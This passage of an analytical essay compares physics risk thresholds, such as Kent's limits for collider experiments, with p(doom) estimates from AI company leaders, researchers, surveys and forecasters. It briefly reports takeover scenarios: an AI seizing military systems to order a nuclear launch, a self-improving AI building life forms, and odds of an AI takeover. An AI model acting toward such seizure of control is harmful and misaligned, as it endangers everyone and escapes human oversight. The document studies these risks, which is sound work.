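|---|---|---|---|
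| HSE: 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.01 | 2 × 10^-12 | 10^-19 |
| Bureau of Reclamation: 100 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.001 | 2 × 10^-13 | 10^-20 |
| Kent: 5 deaths at 1 in a million a year | 0.000005 | 10^-15 | 10^-22 |

The limits that ignore future people range from nearly two million to three billion times lower than Compton's threshold.

The limit in the last column depends on how many people would otherwise live. Kent assumed that about ten billion people would be alive at any time for the billion years the Earth has left, each living a hundred years, which makes 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number alive now, so the limit is ten million times stricter, at 10^-22 a year. If humanity would last only another 10,000 years, the limit is about 10^-17. If it has a 1 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years and otherwise dies out soon, the limit is about 10^-20.

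Kent counts a future life as equal to a present one, and notes that the radiation board also wanted future people protected at least as well as people now. But he concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss when someone is never born. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who answers no has little reason to accept the last column, and Kent does not claim to know how most people would answer.

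### Objections to the derivation

The calculation assumes that a disaster that kills a billion times as many people is a billion times worse. Regulators' limits don't tighten nearly that steeply as deaths increase. The dam thresholds stop falling at a thousand deaths, and the FAA treats any failure that kills two or more people as catastrophic, so a jet with 400 passengers has the same one-in-a-billion limit as one with 50. But the Bureau of Reclamation says it stops lowering its threshold because of diminishing returns. Otherwise, very safe dams above large cities would compete for repair money with dams that are much more likely to fail. That is a sensible way to divide a budget, and it doesn't imply that a million deaths are no worse than a thousand.

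A better objection to the appeal to risk aversion is that insurance and investment involve money. Losing a second thousand dollars hurts more than losing the first because the person is already poorer. Whether deaths work the same way is a moral question that an analogy with insurance can't settle.

Still, the simple proportional rule remains even without risk aversion, and it would have to be very wrong to justify Compton's threshold. Under that rule, HSE's figures imply that an accident with a three-in-a-million chance each year is tolerable if it kills up to about 3,300 people. Defending the threshold on that basis would therefore mean holding that the death of everyone on Earth is no worse than an accident that kills 3,300.

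A more natural defence of Compton is that the bomb might have brought an enormous benefit. The calculation leaves benefits out, which Kent accepts is a partly fair criticism. He replies that the 120-death comparison already includes them, since people would have refused to let the collider kill 120 people even knowing what physics stood to gain. For the much stricter 10^-15 figure, he accepts that benefits might justify a higher risk, but the scientists would then have to argue openly that the risk was worth taking, rather than call it negligible. HSE allows that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war, which helps Compton's case more than the collider's. The case for accepting a risk of several per cent from AI also depends on how much risk a large enough benefit can justify.

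Some physicists and officials at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an easier standard, known as the asteroid test. It accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hitting the Earth. Estimates at the time put that natural risk at 10^-9 to 10^-8 a year. Compton's threshold exceeds that by a factor of at least 300. Kent found even this test unpersuasive. He argued that everyone now alive will die of something within about 120 years, but that does not entitle an industry to kill 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk.

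An activity can meet a limit of 10^-15 a year without anyone being able to prove it. If current physics is right, the collider's risk was zero, so it met any limit. But the strongest bound that Busza and colleagues could derive from the Moon's survival was 2 × 10^-11 over ten years, which is 2,000 times too weak even on their most favourable assumptions.

Theory can give smaller numbers, but it may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 10^-15, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if they have. The real risk is then about

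10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9

which is a million times the calculated figure. To claim 10^-15 honestly, the physicists would need to be almost impossibly sure of their own reasoning. This seems to be the most serious practical difficulty with the limit. Kent acknowledges that very small bounds require great confidence in the assumptions behind them. He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps followed by cautious preliminary experiments, could have reduced the collider's bounds considerably. If an experiment could not meet the standard, he was prepared to see it postponed or abandoned.

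### Limits agreed in advance

Kent's recommendations about procedure do not depend on the number. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He also wanted research on whether an experiment could meet those limits to begin well before it was due to run, and experts with no stake in the result to conduct the debate.

According to Kent, physicists and administrators devised the collider's safety criteria themselves, and the US government approved the project on the basis of the first version of Busza and colleagues' paper. As far as he knew, nobody sought approval again when the paper was revised. He thought a panel at CERN did no better. Its leader told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent argued that when scientists choose a limit after the machine is built, the public may reasonably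 suspect them of defending a conclusion they had already reached.

Aviation and factory regulators now set limits in advance, but they based those limits on risks people already lived with, such as the accident rate for airliners or the risk from the plants at Canvey Island. There is no comparable record for the end of the world. Kent doubted that everyone would agree on a figure such as 10^-20. He hoped for a range of carefully argued published opinions, with policy following the majority view.

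Experts with no stake may be equally difficult to find, because the people who understand a new experiment best usually work in the field. Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support during his work on the paper.

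## What leaders of AI companies have said

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to debate its risk, but many of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from the people running AI companies. They usually gave their estimates in spoken interviews, so the wording of the question matters nearly as much as the number.

### Dario Amodei

In July 2023 an interviewer asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he guessed things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Elsewhere that year he gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent, which Axios still quotes.

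On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, the head of Axios asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for a mixed or disappointing future, so he can hardly have meant them as a careful forecast. The 25 per cent was the top of his 2023 range, so it was not a new, gloomier estimate.

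A year later Amodei stopped answering in this way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That Saturday Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and what the percentage was. According to the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei said he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy, and that there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He now preferred to think of the future as forking, with a very low chance of disaster on the right paths and a chance that could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong ones. Cooper had asked whether AI could kill everyone and Amodei answered about things going wrong, so it is hard to tell whether he had lowered his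 25 per cent estimate or just stopped using it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, though never exactly zero.

He is right that people can change the odds. But anyone with a view about the risk on each path, and about which path the world will take, also has an overall probability:

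P(catastrophe) = P(right path) × P(catastrophe on the right path) + P(wrong path) × P(catastrophe on the wrong path)

Suppose the risk is 1 per cent on the right path and 40 per cent on the wrong one, and the chance of taking the right path is 60 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. Amodei told Cooper that the industry, and to some extent the world, would have to work together. Anthropic therefore cannot choose the path alone, and the risk it faces is closer to 17 per cent than to 1 per cent.

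### Elon Musk

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "will end humanity", but did not explain how he arrived at that range. That October he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

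In July 2026 the editor of The Economist asked Elon Musk whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still 10 to 20 per cent, an estimate he had given before. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he repeated the estimate, while *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account by 赵, reports only that he did not deny it.

In the same interview Musk said that humans would probably not be in charge of the world in ten years. He compared people to chimpanzees, which could hardly expect to dominate a much more intelligent species. He still thought the most likely result was enormous abundance for everybody. Someone who counts permanent loss of control as doom could therefore conclude from this interview that Musk's p(doom) is above 50 per cent.

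At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2026, he was asked whether everyone would be dead within ten years and joked that we will all die one day anyway, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. But he added that the risk would grow with the models unless companies took more precautions, and gave the example of an AI seizing military systems and ordering a nuclear launch.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others

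Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, gave his estimate in 2011, when AI could do far less than it can today. An interviewer asked him for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg's answer concerned the first year after AI reached roughly human level: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." The question is reproduced in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

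The other statements from Google's leaders are vaguer. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", as Axios reported. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said in August 2026 that the odds of extinction were "not zero", which could mean a large or a tiny probability, according to Fortune (2026).

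In a debate between Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, the moderator recalled Hassabis giving a 50 per cent chance of a system with all of humanity's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Versolexis's transcript. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not a p(doom).

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, describing the industry as "building a brain for the world". When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but his statement gave no probability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. He did not give a probability either.

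Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. When an interviewer said that his own p(doom) was probably more than 10 per cent and less than 90, Leike said he would probably give the same range. In 2024 Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave a 50 per cent probability that AI systems would wipe everybody out, over an undefined period and "given the approach we are taking right now".

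Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, has given the most detailed figures. In 2023 he estimated a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to replace human labour, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. The larger figure seems to include the smaller. If so, more than half of the 46 per cent covers outcomes in which most people survive.

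In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that in the same talk Christiano gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year his listeners could not go about life normally because AI had left them dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage.

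### The numbers side by side

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 5 to 50% | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI exists and is "badly done" | Fifteen years old |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 to 20%; 10 to 25% | It "will go wrong" | None | None | Top of range repeated in 2025 |
| Leike, 2023 | 10 to 90% | "p(doom)" | None | None | |
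| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | New figures in 2026 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Future irreversibly damaged | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | New figures in 2026 |
| Mostaque, 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | "Undefined" | Present approach continues | |
| Musk, 2024 | 10 to 20% | AI ends humanity, or "goes bad" | None | None | Repeated or left standing in July 2026 |
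| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Replaced in 2026 by talk of paths |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | Next decade | None | |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None | Fastest, easiest development | |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 20% | Death, enslavement or serious disruption | One year | None | |

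Two people in this table can give the same number and hold very different views. Legg's and Christiano's 2023 figures are conditional on someone building a certain kind of AI, whereas Hubinger's includes the chance that nobody does. Christiano's estimate of even odds is also conditional on reckless development, so someone who expects governments to intervene could accept it and still have a low p(doom).

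The outcomes are just as hard to compare. Axios explained the p(doom) it asked Amodei for as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", while TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, took his answer to mean a society-ending disaster. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could describe either outcome.

Some articles also change the period an estimate covers. Hubinger's estimate was for the ten years to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates his claim as a 10 per cent chance by 2030. Coxon's phrase "end of the decade" had appeared the same week, and the two periods are easy to confuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) makes a similar mistake in its summary. If the risk is constant from year to year, 10 per cent by the end of 2030 is about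 2.4 per cent a year, more than twice the yearly risk that Hubinger's estimate implies.

None of these speakers seems to have published a calculation behind their number. Leike took his range from his interviewer, and Legg's spans a factor of ten. Axios suggests that inside AI laboratories a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who thinks something is a real possibility but has no idea whether it will happen may well say 10 per cent because 1 per cent sounds dismissive and 50 per cent sounds hysterical.

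The website for *If Anyone Builds It* lists many of these numbers but objects to single figures, for much the same reason as Amodei does. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second belief for the first, people may give up on preventing a disaster they could have stopped. The website also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers like baseball cards when, it argues, even 5 per cent should be enough to shut down the field.

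The table leaves out leaders who won't give a figure, including those who think the worry is mistaken. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has publicly quarrelled with Amodei over AI and its regulation, but he is not in the table. The typical leader who gives a figure therefore probably puts the risk higher than the typical leader overall.

### Why they continue

Amodei's first reason is that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 per cent within three or four years (Fortune, 2025). To someone with that experience, delay means that people die of curable diseases. Musk made the same kind of judgement in 2024, when he said that the probable positive scenario outweighed the negative one.

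Amodei and Musk also believe that AI will arrive whatever they do. Amodei thinks that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He and Hassabis discussed slowing down at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries", according to the Hindustan Times article *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. Musk told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. When the editor asked if he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding, he said he would, and added that all anyone could do was reduce the odds of a bad result. After releasing a model in July 2025, he had said that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

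The rocket is a poor comparison because its passengers choose to risk their own lives, while an AI company would risk everyone else's too. Kent made the same objection to industries that impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

The argument that others will build it anyway is somewhat circular, because each company's reason for continuing is that the rest will. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei for committing himself to the race on these grounds. The argument was weakened in September 2026, when Hassabis, Altman and Musk all supported Amodei's call to slow down. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thought that China was too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. But President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", which strengthened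 the argument.

Musk doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the risk of misuse more than the risk of loss of control.

A further reason for Amodei is that he believes Anthropic lowers the total risk through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He thinks the total risk from AI is serious and that his company's marginal risk is negative. Someone who believes both can consistently state a p(doom) of 25 per cent and keep working at that company.

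Anthropic's strategy is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes the record vindicates the strategy, but as Anthropic's CEO he has a stake in that conclusion.

He also wrote in his November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a criterion for deciding whether to continue, but it isn't a risk threshold, because it doesn't include a probability. A person can believe that safe AI is possible and also that there is a 25 per cent chance of getting it wrong.

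### The marketing objection

Sceptics have another explanation for AI leaders' warnings, which is that a technology capable of ending civilisation must be extremely powerful, and that this appeals to investors. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, argues that the industry frightens people in order to sell itself as the remedy. When Hubinger posted his 10 per cent estimate, some people called it fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. Harford sees a drawback even if the fear is sincere, since attention given to AI is not available for nuclear war or pandemics.

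In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, the host told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing". Amodei replied by recounting the history of the company, whose founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 after concluding that AI was about to improve very quickly.

The dates weaken the suspicion that Amodei's warnings are marketing. He was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and gave his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent three years before the company sold shares. Legg gave his range in 2011. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, no longer had a laboratory's product to promote when he gave his figure. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Coxon denied in his resignation post that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and wrote that executives tone down their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. His claim about private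 conversations is hard to check, but he made it while leaving the company that would supposedly benefit.

A commercial motive could also push the numbers down. A company about to sell shares may want investors to believe that its product is powerful, but it presumably doesn't want them to expect a ban. Amodei stopped giving percentages in September 2026. By November, when Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange according to CEO Interviews' *The making of Anthropic*, he was describing the risk as one that the right choices could make very small. This may be an honest change of emphasis, and he was calling for legislation at the same time, but the simplest version of the marketing theory predicts the opposite change. In a September interview he accused the industry of lying about the risks "for too long", a phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

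A speaker's motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount their number, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a different criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and that the predictions of extinction are not. This criticism applies whether or not the speaker is sincere, and it also applies to anyone who puts the risk at zero.

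Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. He objects to letting the industry police itself at all, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

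## What AI researchers, forecasters and surveys say

People who don't run AI companies disagree even more widely about the danger, with stated probabilities ranging from effectively zero to 99 per cent. Surveys cover many more people, but the answers depend on how the question is worded and who replies.

### Individual researchers

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for computing. In 2023 Bengio said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to the list of quotations on If Anyone Builds It. LeCun's figure is below 0.01 per cent, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which matches it with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". Bengio's figure is therefore at least 2,000 times LeCun's. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent is about 33 times Compton's threshold, but his actual estimate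 may be far lower.

Hinton gave the 10 to 20 per cent estimate already mentioned, but he said in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". The higher number may be his own reading of the evidence, and the lower one his estimate after allowing for colleagues who disagree with him. If so, averaging the lower number with LeCun's would count LeCun's opinion twice.

Researchers' estimates also depend on which outcome they are estimating. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 was about 20 per cent, which includes disasters that most people survive. Christiano's 2023 estimates were 20 per cent for most humans dying and 46 per cent for an irreversibly damaged future. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human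 AI at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 per cent, up from about 20 per cent two years earlier. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts his at 99 per cent.

Most of these estimates come from people worried enough to talk about the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part.

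The people who give high numbers also tend to know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes urgent warnings from Christiano and from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the non-profit METR, and notes that they are married. If ten colleagues who discuss the subject every week all say 20 per cent, their agreement is weaker evidence than if ten people had reached that figure independently.

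Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will be a tool people can control or an agent they can't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that they fell into two camps along these lines. He also found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This lack of exposure may keep their estimates low, but it may also be that people who aren't worried don't read about AI safety.

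Experts also disagree on the more practical question of how software would kill everyone. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested to Scripps News that a self-improving AI might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared building a virus this way to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Soares would presumably reply that a superintelligence would be better at this kind of assembly.

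### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveying a whole field avoids hand-picking whose views to report. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

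Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three further questions, assigned at random.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
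|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | 5% |

The third row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a change of wording that should have lowered the median doubled it. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10 per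 cent.

The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but its respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. They dropped people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the broad question in the second row of the table, the median had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three extinction questions, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

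These answers predate the AI incidents of 2026. Grace's team also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

It isn't clear how much of the 10 per cent refers to extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the phrase about disempowerment broadens the question, and that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Newspapers that report "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" therefore overstate the result.

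Between 85 and 90 per cent of the people invited didn't answer, and those who did may be unusually anxious. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this matters much. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question got to the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. This also counts against the idea that researchers give low numbers only because they haven't considered the matter.

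A rough calculation suggests how much bias the results could absorb. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, and call their true share of the field s. Then

0.51 = 2s ÷ (2s + 1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 0.34. Even with a bias of that size, a third of the field would still put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

Critics, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, have also objected that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. But in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked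 an open question, according to Portfolio. That doesn't contradict the 10 per cent, because researchers can think there is a small chance of extinction and still worry more about other risks.

### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict, often by comparing specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions that have already been settled. In 2022 it held a long tournament on threats to humanity, and Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and 2.1 per cent.

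The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* concluded from this that superforecasters are more optimistic than AI experts. It is less clear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events a few months or years away, and nobody has a track record on events a century away. The experts know more about AI, but people who already fear it are more likely to become experts in its dangers. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction is more than 1,200 times Compton's threshold.

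More troublingly, Karger and colleagues found that wording could greatly change people's answers. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and was asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Its probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A 5 per cent answer reduced by a factor of a million would be one in 20 million, well below Compton's threshold.

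Grace thinks this is unlikely to explain her own results. Researchers have observed the effect only once, as far as she knows, and a person who really believed in a one-in-a-million risk would probably type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She adds that people who have thought hard about the subject, and have presumably met other examples of rare events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good arguments against reading 5 per cent as one in a million, but weaker ones against the suspicion that many people have no stable number in mind and pick one that suits the form of the question.

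FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for measurable predictions and then checks them. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect much less progress than the heads of AI companies do, but more than the public does. The experts predicted that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median prediction was 10 per cent. Expecting slow progress is one reason to give a low p(doom).

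In late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article relied on this research to answer whether AI will kill us all. It concluded "probably not", but described the odds as still worryingly high. Up to 90 per cent of people could survive such a disaster, so even a high estimate would be weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

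Other forecasts lie between the experts' and the superforecasters'. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the mean estimate of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the risk from all threats together was about one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI, though his total covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

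### Averages and what they hide

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted the broad question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction mostly take the risk seriously already. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the two surveys.

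The researchers' mean of 16.2 per cent is more than three times their median of 5 per cent, although both figures summarise the same 1,321 answers. A few high answers can raise a mean without changing the median. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 15 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.6. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the 2024 survey said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. Neither the mean nor the median shows how widely the answers vary.

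An average can also hide the uncertainty inside one person's estimate. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, made this argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a competition. He surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. One step, for example, was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The average answers for the six steps multiply to

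0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187

or 18.7 per cent. When he asked the same people for the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2 per cent. Bates's own best estimate is about 1.6 per cent, and he concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

A simplified example with two steps shows his reasoning. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 1 per cent. The average for each step is 45.5 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives an overall risk of about 21 per cent. But the four possible combinations have overall risks of 81 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.9 per cent and 0.01 per cent, so the risk is below 1 per cent in three of the four. Low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones because one unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely.

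Bates is right about the distribution, at least if the steps are separate and all necessary, but that doesn't mean a decision-maker should use the lower number. The four risks above still average about 21 per cent, so someone who must decide today, without knowing which combination is real, faces a 21 per cent risk. Bates's 1.6 per cent is closer to the risk in a typical world. His advice to spend more on finding out which world we live in still holds. In the example, learning that one step has only a 1 per cent chance would cut the risk to below 1 per cent.

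### Guesses without a base rate

There is no base rate for AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past cases to count. Compton's colleagues had no base rate either, but they could do a calculation. In *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for such a calculation, because the theory of intelligence is much weaker than nuclear physics.

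The researchers' other forecasts give little reason for confidence. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When Grace's team asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people imagine something different, but a 56-year gap between two similar events suggests that neither date deserves much trust. If experts' forecasts of when the technology will arrive are this inconsistent, there is no reason to expect their forecasts of its effects to be better.

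Grace largely accepts this. She calls the answers rough estimates and would rather they prompt urgent research than have anyone act on the exact numbers. But she argues that there is no alternative to guessing, because policies already depend on guesses about the future. The survey also refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, even if every number in it is wrong.

A simple sum shows what a decision to proceed implies. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if things go well and L the loss if they don't, with B and L in the same units. On average, going ahead does more good than harm only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which means

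p < B ÷ (B + L)

Someone who thinks the loss from a catastrophe would be 99 times as large as the benefit, and goes ahead for the sake of that benefit, is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1 per cent. This is true even if they say the probability is unknowable.

The reply shows only that the decision-maker must think p is below some level, and that level depends on how they value the outcomes. It gives no reason to accept the surveys' 5 or 10 per cent. It does mean that both sides have to justify their figures, since "nobody knows" supports 0.0003 per cent no better than it supports 10 per cent.

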